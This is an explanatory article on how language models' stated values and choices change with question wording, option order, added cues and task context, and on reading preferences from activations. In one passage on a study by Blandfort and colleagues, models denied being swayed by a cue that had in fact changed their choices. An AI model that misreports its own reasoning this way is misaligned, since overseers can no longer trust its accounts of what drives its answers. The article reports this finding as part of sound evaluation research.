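# Prompt sensitivity of language models' stated values and the stability of internal measures

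## How can a language model's values be read from its answers and from its activations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will answer questions about what it favours, such as how important family is, whether a government should abolish the death penalty, or which of two outcomes it would rather see. A stated value is a value that a researcher attributes to a model based on such answers. The answers depend on the question's format as well as its content. Format means the wording, the answer options, their labels and order, and whether the model must rate, choose or write freely. Rewording a sentence or reversing the order of the options can change the answer. Some researchers therefore also study the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, hoping to find a preference that doesn't change with the format.

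### From prompt to answer

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because attention never uses information from later tokens, text that comes later in a prompt cannot change an earlier token's activations.

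At the last token of the prompt, the model converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. At a temperature setting of 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token.

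Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of human text. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) argue in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that this stage alone gives a reason to expect models to be sensitive to format. In human writing, tone and word choice vary with the writer's mood, personality and social habits, so a model can learn that a different phrasing predicts a different continuation even when the writer wants the same thing. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using methods that vary between models. Kunievsky and Evans contrast Meta's Llama 3, which relies mainly on worked examples of instructions and on human preference data, with Google's Gemma 3, which adds imitation of a larger model and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

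According to *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), post-training also makes a helpful assistant the model's default persona, the character in whose voice it replies. A prompt can bring out other personas with quite different preferences, so a stated value may belong to a persona and not to the model as a whole.

"Value" here means a tendency to favour some outcomes, acts or principles over others. Researchers disagree about whether models have values in any richer sense. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that coherent value systems have already emerged in large models, though they acknowledge that many researchers assume the opposite. Gilg and colleagues write more cautiously of preferences "in some sense". Researchers can measure these tendencies without settling the dispute, since all sides agree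 that models pick some options more often than others.

### Survey answers, choices and free text

The oldest approach is to give the model questionnaires written for people. The World Values Survey, whose seventh wave reached more than 129,000 respondents, asks, for example, how important family is in the respondent's life and offers a short list of graded answers. Another questionnaire, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, is based on the ten basic values distinguished by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It describes a person in a sentence or two and asks how much the respondent resembles that person. Psychologists tested these questionnaires on humans, and one that gives steady results with people may not do so with a language model.

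Even when the question is fixed, a researcher must decide what counts as the model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes three methods, each of which gives a probability for every option.

The option-token method reads the logits for the option labels, say A to D, at the point where the answer should begin, and applies softmax to those labels alone:

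$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

This method compares only the probabilities of the answer letters and ignores everything else the model might have written. Suppose a model gives 96% of its probability to "I", as the start of "I would choose", 3% to "A" and 1% to "B". The method then reports 75% for A and 25% for B, even though the model would start its reply with one of those letters only 4% of the time. The result can also depend on which token is used for each letter. Many vocabularies have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, and Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two could change the top answer on more than half the questions.

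Sequence perplexity scores the whole answer, for instance "A. Strongly agree". Perplexity measures how surprising a string is to the model. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the string's tokens, so a long option pays no penalty merely for its length. Dividing each option's inverse perplexity by the sum over all options gives the distribution:

$$p_k = \frac{1/\mathrm{ppl}_k}{\sum_j 1/\mathrm{ppl}_j}$$

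The third method samples N written answers from the model, extracts the chosen option from each and reports each option's share. It comes closest to what a user sees, and it is the only one of the three that works on every commercial model, since the other two need token probabilities that some companies do not release. However, its estimates are coarse. With the ten samples Shen and colleagues drew, an option with a true probability of 10% fails to appear about 35% of the time. None of the three methods proved stable when Shen and colleagues varied the format.

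Pairwise choice replaces the questionnaire with many small decisions. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, as options A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, for 102,960 queries.

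To turn choices into numbers they use a Thurstonian model. It assumes that each outcome o has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next around a mean, following a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The model chooses x over y whenever x's utility happens to come out higher, which occurs with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$$

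Here d is the gap between the two means, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A fitting procedure searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simplified version with every σ fixed at 1. In this version, a gap of 1 between two means predicts that the model picks the outcome with the higher mean 76% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 92%.

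Researchers commonly treat the quality of the fit as a sign of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, required each fitted ranking to predict more than 85% of choices on pairs not used in the fitting. A good fit shows that one ordering accounts for the choices made in one format, but another format might produce a different ordering. A good fit also doesn't show what the ordering is based on, since a ranking could perfectly fit the choices of a model that always picked the longer description.

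The way Mazeika and colleagues handle option order builds an interpretation into the utilities. Models show position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Mazeika and colleagues ask every question in both orders and average the results, so a model that answers "A" both times counts as indifferent. They argue that models do express indifference this way. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over orders also improved the fit across many models. But a fixed bias towards "A" that outweighs weak preferences but not strong ones would produce the same results, including the improved fit. Under either interpretation, the averaged utilities stay the same when the order is reversed because the procedure already averages over both orders.

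Free-text questions give the model no options to choose from. Mazeika and colleagues asked models which painting they would save from a burning museum, then checked whether the reply named the painting with the highest fitted utility. When a reply has no short answer to extract, researchers often have a second model score it, as Gilg and colleagues did when they had one rate replies for "evilness". Researchers must still decide which differences between replies count. Kunievsky and Evans point out that "three" and "3" are different outputs but the same answer, and they suggest either sorting replies into categories or comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The scorer's judgment can also depend on format, such as the order in which it sees two texts, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* showed its judges every pair of finished pieces in both orders.

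### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple model that predicts some quantity from activations. For preferences it usually takes the linear form

$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$$

in which x is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, w a vector of learned weights, b a constant, and the result the predicted utility. Gilg and colleagues first fitted utilities to a model's choices among 6,000 tasks. They then recorded activations at the token that closes the user's message, used 4,000 tasks to learn w and b, 1,000 to tune the procedure and the last 1,000 to test it. In Gemma-3-27B, one of their two models, x has 5,376 entries. That is more weights than training tasks, so they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and keeps the probe from merely memorising its data. They call w the preference vector.

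A successful probe shows that a model's choices can be predicted from its activations, but the probe might be detecting only the topic of each task. If a model likes coding tasks and dislikes harmful ones, a probe that detects topics will predict its utilities fairly well. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a comparison probe on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which represents a task's content and has no access to the first model's preferences.

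A direction is a vector in activation space, such as w, that a researcher takes to represent a concept. Projecting a new activation vector onto the direction, by taking their dot product, gives a score. A method of finding a direction that takes less computation is to collect activations from two sets of prompts, such as liked and disliked outcomes, and subtract the average of one set from the average of the other. The result also reflects any other differences between the two sets, such as length, topic or format. Gilg and colleagues cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who found 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by comparing averages over stories written to express each emotion.

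Neither recipe shows whether the model uses the direction. Steering tests for this by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so that x becomes x + cv, and observing the output. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens of one task, subtracted it from the tokens of the other, and recorded which task the model chose. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length. If choices follow the sign of c, the direction can influence them, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it without steering.

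Activation patching swaps in activations from a real run in place of an artificial push. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, ran a model on a political statement and stored its activations, ran it again on a rewritten statement, and in the second run replaced the activations of one component with the stored ones. They scored the result as

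$$R = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{original}}}$$

where each d is a distance from the first run's distribution of answers, with the patch and without it. An R of 1 means that the swap brought the first answer back completely, and an R of 0 that it did nothing. Patching finds places that are sufficient to carry the difference between two answers. The difference may have arisen earlier and simply be passing through.

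### Which changes ought to leave the answer alone?

Kunievsky and Evans argue that a model that responds to what a user means should give the same distribution of responses to two prompts that express the same intent, and different distributions to prompts that express different intents. Both conditions are necessary because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a method that assigned equal probability to every option on every question would be perfectly robust but would measure nothing.

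A meaning-preserving change alters a question's format but not its content. Examples are relabelling the options from A–D to 0–3, reversing their order, and replacing "request a certificate" with "make a request for a certificate". The first condition applies fully to these changes, because if the answer changes, something other than the content caused it.

It is less clear whether a model's answer should stay the same when only the framing changes. "The treatment saves 90 patients in 100" and "the treatment loses 10 patients in 100" report the same fact, but the second draws attention to the deaths, and a listener may reasonably infer something from the speaker's choice of wording. Some of the rewrites that Huang and colleagues class as meaning-preserving are similarly borderline. "It is a vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" has the same truth conditions as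 the plain sentence, but it suggests a contrast with some other document. A large change in the model's answer to such a sentence would still be odd, though a small one is not obviously a fault.

A context change alters the situation in which the model answers, for example by assigning a persona, naming a country or stating a liking. Such changes can give the model a reason to answer differently. Shen and colleagues add a country to the prompt and count it in a method's favour if the answers move closer to those of survey respondents there. Gilg and colleagues tell a model that it adores cheese and check that the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks rise. In both tests, an unchanged result would be a failure. Context can also be irrelevant to the question. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after long software-engineering logs, which are no reason to revise a preference about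 saving a child.

It is hard to show that a paraphrase preserves meaning. Kunievsky and Evans produced their paraphrases by translating prompts through a chain of languages and back into English, then filtered the results with GPT-4.1 and had people check them. They concede that some paraphrases may still differ from the originals in framing or implied assumptions. Huang and colleagues checked every rewrite by hand and concede the same. Any measured effect of wording may therefore partly reflect differences in meaning.

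### Measuring how far an answer moves

The simplest statistic is the mismatch rate, the share of questions on which the top answer changes between two formats. Huang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the flip rate, which counts only changes between agreement and disagreement. They exclude every pair in which either version failed to produce a clear leaning over 30 samples, so their flip rate doesn't cover statements on which the model is near neutral, where one might expect wording to matter most.

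Both rates ignore movement that falls short of changing the answer. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares whole distributions. For distributions p and q with average m, it is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A shift from 10/90 to 40/60 over two options leaves the top answer in place and has a distance of 0.30. A shift from 51/49 to 49/51 changes the top answer, with a distance of only 0.02.

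A third approach asks how much of the total variation in a model's ratings comes from wording. Kunievsky and Evans split the variance of a response y into a part due to the item i (the thing asked about), a part due to the wording w, and a remainder due to random sampling:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_i(E[y|i]) + E_i[\mathrm{Var}_w(E[y|i,w])] + E_{i,w}[\mathrm{Var}(y|i,w)]$$

Dividing each part by the total gives shares that sum to one. Kunievsky and Evans applied this split to quantitative guesses about topics such as travel and personal finance, and Huang and colleagues extended it to ratings of political statements.

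An invented example shows how the statistics can differ. A model rates three policies from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each policy has two wordings, and the model rates each wording twice.

| Policy | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Means | Changes side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free school meals | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 6.5 and 5.5 | No |
| Voting at 16 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 4.5 and 2.5 | Yes |
| A ban on private cars | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | No |

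The policies' overall means are 6, 3.5 and 1.5, with a variance of 3.39. The wording variances are 0.25, 1 and 0, which average 0.42, and the sampling variance is 0.25 throughout. Differences between policies account for 84% of the total variance of 4.06, wording for 10% and sampling for 6%. Yet the model changed sides on one of the three policies. (Two samples would be far too few to establish a clear leaning under the rule of Huang and colleagues.) The model would look steady to a reader who saw only the 10% and erratic to one who saw only the 33%.

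The shares also depend on which items the researcher includes. If every rating of school meals were two points lower and every rating of the car ban two points higher, the effect of wording on each policy would not change. But the policies' ratings would be closer together, so the wording share would rise from 10% to 58%. The share can also understate the effect of wording when a model's replies are mostly noise. In Kunievsky and Evans's tests, the two smallest models had low wording shares because sampling caused most of the variation. Huang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by also reporting the effect of wording in rating points, as a root-mean-square difference between versions. In the example, this difference is 1.29 points both before and after the adjustment.

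### Readout distortion and inherited instability

Suppose a model's rating of voting at 16 falls from 4.5 to 2.5 when only the wording of the prompt changes. There are two broad explanations for what happened inside the model.

According to the readout-distortion hypothesis, the model has one internal preference u(i) about item i, and the format affects only how that preference is converted into an answer: answer = g_f(u(i)), where the function g_f depends on the format f. Position bias would be an example if it is a tendency to answer "A" that arises late in the computation and is unrelated to how the model evaluates the options. If the hypothesis is correct, a probe that captures u should return the same score for voting at 16 in both wordings, even though the rating drops by two points.

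According to the inherited-instability hypothesis, the internal quantity itself depends on the format, so that answer = g(u(i, f)). If a change of format lowers the rating, it should therefore lower a probe score too. Internal measurements would then have the same problem that led researchers to use them.

The variance split can quantify this contrast. Probe scores have no sampling variance, because activations are fixed once the prompt is fixed, so a fair comparison also removes sampling variance from the answers. In the example, the item then accounts for 89% of the remaining variance in the answers. If readout distortion is the explanation, the item should account for close to 100% of the variance in probe scores for the same three policies. If inherited instability is the explanation, that share should be near 89%, and the scores should move most on voting at 16. Results in between are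 possible, since a format could disturb both the preference and its expression.

Three features of probes complicate the test. First, activations carry information about format as well as preference, so a new format may raise or lower every score by the same amount. This is much less damaging than a change in the ranking of items, so studies need to report rankings alongside raw scores. Second, a probe trained on choices averaged over both option orders learns to predict a target that doesn't depend on order, so its stability when the options are reversed may come from the training and not from the model. Third, the result depends on which token the probe reads. If the description of a policy comes before the answer options, the activations on the description are identical in either order, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A probe reading there would pass the test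 automatically. At the last token before the answer, the activations may already encode the model's reply, and the probe may be reading that instead of the preference behind it.

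## How far do stated values and choices move when a question is reworded, reordered or reframed?

Researchers have measured how far models' answers move on questionnaires, forced choices and decisions embedded in longer tasks. The results range from almost no change to a complete reversal. Much depends on how researchers score the answers and how close the options are to begin with.

### Questionnaires in new formats

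Shen and colleagues asked open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters 206 questions from the World Values Survey, using three prompt styles. One was a plain instruction, one started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and one showed a solved example about which animal lives in water before the survey question. They also reversed the order of the answers, so that "Very important" moved from A to D, and replaced the letters with the digits 0 to 3.

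Changing the prompt style altered the top answer on a considerable share of questions under every scoring method. Researchers often average over several prompts to guard against this, but the order and labels of the options still had a marked effect after Shen and colleagues averaged over all three styles. Sequence perplexity, which scores the whole answer string, was the steadiest method overall, with the lowest Jensen-Shannon distances between prompt styles on every model. Sampling written answers was steadier than reading option tokens when the options were reordered or relabelled, at least on the Llama and Qwen models, but neither method was consistently steadier across prompt styles.

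Part of perplexity's advantage may be arithmetic. Once a model has written "A", the rest of "A. Strongly agree" is nearly certain, because the prompt lists the option in full. If the string has four tokens, its inverse perplexity is then roughly the fourth root of the probability of "A", and taking fourth roots brings unequal probabilities closer together. The earlier example's shift from 10/90 to 40/60, a distance of 0.30, would become a shift from about 37/63 to 47/53, a distance of 0.09, although the model behaves the same way. The mismatch rate is unaffected because the top answer stays the same. On that measure, Shen and colleagues report that perplexity does better across prompt styles only for three 7-billion-parameter models, Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral.

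The two statistics also diverged for text-completion models, which have had no post-training. Most of these models changed their top answer more often than their instruction-tuned counterparts did, but their answer distributions moved less. They gave the options similar probabilities, so a small shift was enough to change the top answer.

Models that were sensitive to prompt style also tended to be sensitive to the order and labels of the options. Across models, the mismatch rates for these two kinds of change correlated at 0.90 for option tokens, 0.65 for perplexity and 0.93 for written answers. Averaging over all these formats should give a steadier estimate, but it may still be a poor guide to conduct. Shen and colleagues compared the averaged survey answers with the models' ratings of related actions, such as preparing a room for elderly in-laws or suggesting a care home instead. The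 correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared format effects with differences between countries, which makes the size of the effects easier to judge. They were testing claims about cultural alignment, the match between a model's answers and those of people from a given culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They then reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of the chosen option instead of its number. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the format effects frequently exceeded it.

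The typical difference between countries was itself only about a third of a step on a four-point scale, where neighbouring answers are 0.33 apart once the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. However, the effect size used by Khan and colleagues understates the movement. Their formula multiplies each format's mean by its share of the answers before subtracting, so with equal shares the result is half the actual gap. An effect of 0.114 then corresponds to a gap of 0.23, or about two-thirds of a step. Khan and colleagues also cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that small changes in phrasing could move answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study.

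Asking about values indirectly did not remove the sensitivity to prompts. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the five models to rate 600 pairs. Varying the rating scale between four, five and six points had a small effect, at most 0.088 on any cultural dimension. Telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach had an effect of up to 0.367 on the same statistic. Khan and colleagues treat the roles as trivial variations because all three should agree on what makes a good letter. That is debatable, since an employer and an applicant may want different things from a letter, and a new role changes the context. Asking for reasons before the rating is less open to this objection. It had an effect of 0.770 on the preference between long-term and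 short-term orientation, by their measure for two-way comparisons, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy.

### Option order can reverse a finding

An experiment on training suggests that researchers should check whether format adds the same error to every model they compare. They sometimes hope it does, because the comparison would then still be valid. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected survey questions that most people in one group answered differently from most people in another, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on datasets in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of the answers came from one group. The models exaggerated the mixture in their training data. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 60% Democratic answers, gave the Democratic answer on 72%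 of the questions where it matched either group.

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained models with other prompt templates. Asking for the model's "own view", or adding that there was no right answer, changed the results little. But when they reversed the order of the answers and still numbered them upwards from 1, the effect reversed in most cases, so that training on more of one group's answers made a model appear closer to the other group.

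Suppose, for example, that most Democrats choose option 1, "strongly favour", on some policy, and most Republicans choose option 4, "strongly oppose". A model trained on the Democratic answer may learn to favour the policy, or only to write "1" after that question. Both produce the same answer when the options are in their original order. When the order is reversed, "1" means "strongly oppose", so a model that has learned only the number will give the typical Republican answer.

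Liu and colleagues conclude that their models, trained only on survey opinions, had learned preferences tied to the labels. Results from some of these models on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two numbered options, support this. Option 1 is correct on 51% of the questions, but the models chose it on anywhere from 13% to 95% of them. Replacing the numbers with letters in the survey questions also weakened the effect of training but did not reverse it.

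Liu and colleagues describe the exaggeration as robust to the evaluation template, which is fair for the two rewordings, but testing the models only in reversed order would usually have shown the opposite effect. The problem also appears in three ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose answers in reversed order differed from their answers under the other templates on 47% to 51% of questions. The other templates had average disagreement rates of 28% to 45%, including their disagreements with the reversed order.

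### Counterbalancing

The usual protection against position bias is counterbalancing. A researcher asks each question in every order equally often, or at random, and combines the results. With two options the logic is simple. Let v be the model's preference for x over y and b its bias towards whichever option comes first, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, or logit). The model picks the first option with log-odds v + b when x is first, and −v + b when y is first. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias:

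$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{logit} P(\text{first} \mid x \text{ first}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{first} \mid y \text{ first})\right]$$

Many researchers, including Mazeika and colleagues, average the two choice rates instead, which removes less of the bias's effect. Suppose v is 1 and b is 3. Without any position bias, the model would choose x 73% of the time. With the bias, it chooses x 98% of the time when x is first and 12% when x is second, for an average of 55%. Averaging keeps the bias from favouring either item, but it makes a real preference look like near-indifference. The preference is visible only in the separate results for each order.

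The best evidence for stability comes from forced choices with counterbalancing. The main example is *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) summarise its robustness checks in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. The fitted utilities stayed coherent when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, changed the capitalisation, phrasing or option labels, or put unrelated text in front. Trhlik and colleagues also describe an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o-mini to compare countries, cities and neighbourhoods in 20.3 million queries. The model gave consistent answers in both orders 97% of the time.

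These checks are evidence that models' choices are not mostly noise, but they are less informative about choices between outcomes a model values almost equally. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* vary widely, so their overall ranking can stay almost the same even if many neighbouring outcomes change places.

Counterbalancing also cannot show how a model would answer if it could decline to choose. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about 11 of the countries on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, and again found unequal values. When they used a five-point scale with "No preference" as the midpoint, GPT-4o chose that option in 100% of comparisons. They conclude that such preferences are largely products of the method, and that calling them deeply ingrained biases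 goes too far.

A neutral option gives the model an answer that few people would criticise, so the result could also mean that a weak tendency matters only when the model has to choose. Adding the option also changes the question slightly, from which country the model favours to whether it favours either. The experiment does show that a forced choice cannot distinguish a tendency the model would act on freely from one that appears only when it must choose. It doesn't test the size of the original effects, because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives.

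### Consistency needs a change of content as a control

A model's answers can also be steady because they depend too little on the content of the question. Counterbalancing does not detect this, since a model that always preferred the longer description would choose the same option in both orders. Researchers therefore also need to change the values at stake while keeping the rest of the case the same. If the answer stays the same under a new format but changes when the content is reversed, they have better reason to think that it depends on the content.

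For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical cases in which a doctor must choose between two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Each choice favours some of four values (autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice) at the expense of others. Two physicians reviewed every case. The models being tested replied in free text, in the role of an experienced physician, and another model extracted their decisions.

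Chandak and colleagues put each of 50 cases to 12 models ten times at temperature 1. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Twenty-five physicians also answered the cases, and in 24 of the 50, neither recommendation won more than 70% of their votes. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. Their recommendations did change when the value-relevant content changed substantively, so their consistency did not come simply from ignoring that content.

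Repeating a question is a weaker test than rewriting it, because it measures only the randomness of sampling. Chandak and colleagues, however, randomised the order of the two recommendations, so a strong position bias would have shown up as disagreement to the extent that the order varied between repeats. The cases could also produce more stable answers than survey items, because each one describes a patient's history, circumstances and wishes, and the model can reason in prose before answering. A question about how important family is gives the model almost nothing to reason from.

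### One sentence can move a choice

Adding a sentence to a question tests something different from rewording it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models to choose between two options, then added a cue in favour of one or the other. In their triage task, the options were groups of people to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. The cue might be a statement that the user would personally prefer to save the young, that a survey had favoured them, or that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour them. A matching cue favoured the old. The seven types of cue also included role-play and sets of three worked examples.

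The study tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, on the triage task and two existing benchmarks, BBQ (questions about social stereotypes) and DailyDilemmas (everyday moral conflicts). The triage task counterbalanced the order of the options and the sizes of the groups, so that neither could explain a cue's effect.

| Benchmark | Average shift in choice rate after a cue | Average shift on re-running without a cue |
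|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

Some shifts were far larger. On one set of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose one age group 47% of the time. That rate moved to 2% or 95% depending on which age group the prompt said a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour.

Among conditions in which a model initially showed no detectable preference, the paired cues revealed that the model was significantly easier to push one way than the other in 44% of those on triage and 39% of those on BBQ. Some cues had the opposite of the intended effect. GPT-5.2 chose to save the young 57% of the time without a cue and 70% of the time when the user expressed a preference for saving the old. Reversals of this kind made up 18% of the significant effects on triage, 11% of those on BBQ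 and almost none of those on DailyDilemmas.

Most of these cues change the context, and a model may be right to follow some of them. An assistant may sensibly defer to its user on a matter of taste, though it is less clear that it should defer on whose life to save. Worked examples can look like instructions about the task. When Blandfort and colleagues switched reasoning on, the effect of worked examples more than tripled on both triage and BBQ, and the models' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to infer a hidden rule. Reasoning greatly weakened the effect of appeals to emotion and to the user's preference on triage, but changed that effect much less on BBQ.

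Other shifts are harder to defend as good judgment. With reasoning on, a random string of characters had no significant effect on DeepSeek V3.2, but it shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices between rich and poor people in every test. A false sum at the end of the prompt did the same to both Llama and GPT-5.2. Blandfort and colleagues also wrote ten variants of the sentence about the user's preference. The direction of its effect mostly stayed the same, but the size sometimes changed. When the user preferred saving the old, Llama chose the young 27% of the time with the original wording and 0.1% with a passive version.

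Asking the model whether a cue affected it does not solve the problem. In a follow-up of 5,200 trials from conditions where cues had backfired, the models correctly identified the cue but denied being influenced by it 78% of the time. Nearly all of these trials came from GPT-5.2, so the figure may not apply to other models. Blandfort and colleagues describe their method as a test of choice behaviour under pressure and do not claim that it measures a model's values directly.

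### The same choice inside different tasks

The task in which a question appears can affect the answer even though, unlike a cue, it doesn't openly recommend one. People also seldom ask models bare value questions in practice. Trhlik and colleagues therefore placed the same choices in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, and a neutral version with only the question. One line at the start named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

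In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as having "better vibes" or a more interesting culture. The other two, being more democratic and having a higher life expectancy, were factual or nearly so. Trhlik and colleagues asked about all 105 pairs of countries in both orders and repeated each query 20 times per context, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

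They then compared the contexts in pairs. Five contexts make ten pairs, so five models and six traits give 300 comparisons. They ran a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test on each, which checks whether two contexts favour different winners after allowing for which countries the model was comparing. They kept only the choices where a model picked the same country in both orders, about 80% of the total, so simple position bias cannot explain the results. The contexts differed significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 40% for subjective traits and 31% for the other two.

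The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") moved by an average of 1.9 places across contexts on subjective traits, but by only 0.4 on factual ones. Relative to its own average, every model leaned more towards the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when given only the bare question (the neutral prompt). An audit that uses only neutral prompts would therefore find more favouritism towards the North than the same model shows on average in other contexts. The answers moved far less when Trhlik and colleagues paraphrased the prompts or changed the temperature instead of the context.

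The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The broad order of categories held across contexts, consistent with the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues. Rankings within a category changed substantially, especially on more subjective matters. The exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of two lives to one in one context could therefore be about five to one in another.

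Exchange rates can swing this much while broad rankings hold because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues fit a logarithmic curve to the utility of having n units of an outcome x:

$$U_x(n) = a_x \ln n + b_x$$

One unit of y has utility b_y, because ln 1 is 0. Setting the two utilities equal gives the number of units of x that the model treats as worth one unit of y:

$$n = e^{(b_y - b_x)/a_x}$$

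The exponential magnifies small differences. If a_x is 1, raising the gap between b_y and b_x by 0.9 multiplies the exchange rate by about 2.5. In the simplified Thurstonian model described earlier, widening a gap from 0 to 0.9 changes indifference into choosing one outcome 74% of the time, which is noticeable but too small to reorder outcomes that are far apart. A precise-looking exchange rate is therefore among the least reliable numbers to take from such a model, even when the model's ranking of outcomes is sound.

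Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model's reported preferences depend on context and are not fixed properties of the model. The evidence supports this for close comparisons and exchange rates, but less so for broad priorities. Some shifts are also defensible. A writer could reasonably choose a different country for a light-hearted video than for a news report, and the video script requires the model to speak in the user's voice, which is close to assigning it a persona. A change in the relative value a model places on human lives is harder to justify.

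### Close calls and model size

The same change in wording, order or framing affects a model's choices less when the model already leans strongly towards one option. Adding 1 to the log-odds moves a choice rate from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. This helps to explain why the text-completion models tested by Shen and colleagues changed their top answers so readily, and why models rank outcomes within a category less consistently than they rank the categories themselves. Headline results therefore also depend on the choice of items. A researcher can make a model look stable by asking it to compare a child's life with a pet parrot, or erratic by asking which of two similar countries has better vibes.

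Shen and colleagues found that larger models were more stable under all three scoring methods, both when the prompt style changed and when the options changed. But all five models that Khan and colleagues tested, including one with 405 billion parameters, changed their answers significantly when the options were presented differently.

Deployment context, by contrast, seems to affect more capable models more. Out of 60 comparisons per model, Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other three models had between 20 and 22. A more capable model may be better both at ignoring the label on an option and at adapting to a task, in which case both results reflect closer attention to meaning. However, five models from four developers are too few to establish this, and a count of significant differences doesn't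 measure how large they are. If a model answers almost identically on every repeat, even a small difference between contexts will be significant. This may be why Claude had more significant differences on democracy and life expectancy (14 out of 20) than its results on any subjective trait would suggest, although the factual rankings moved little overall.

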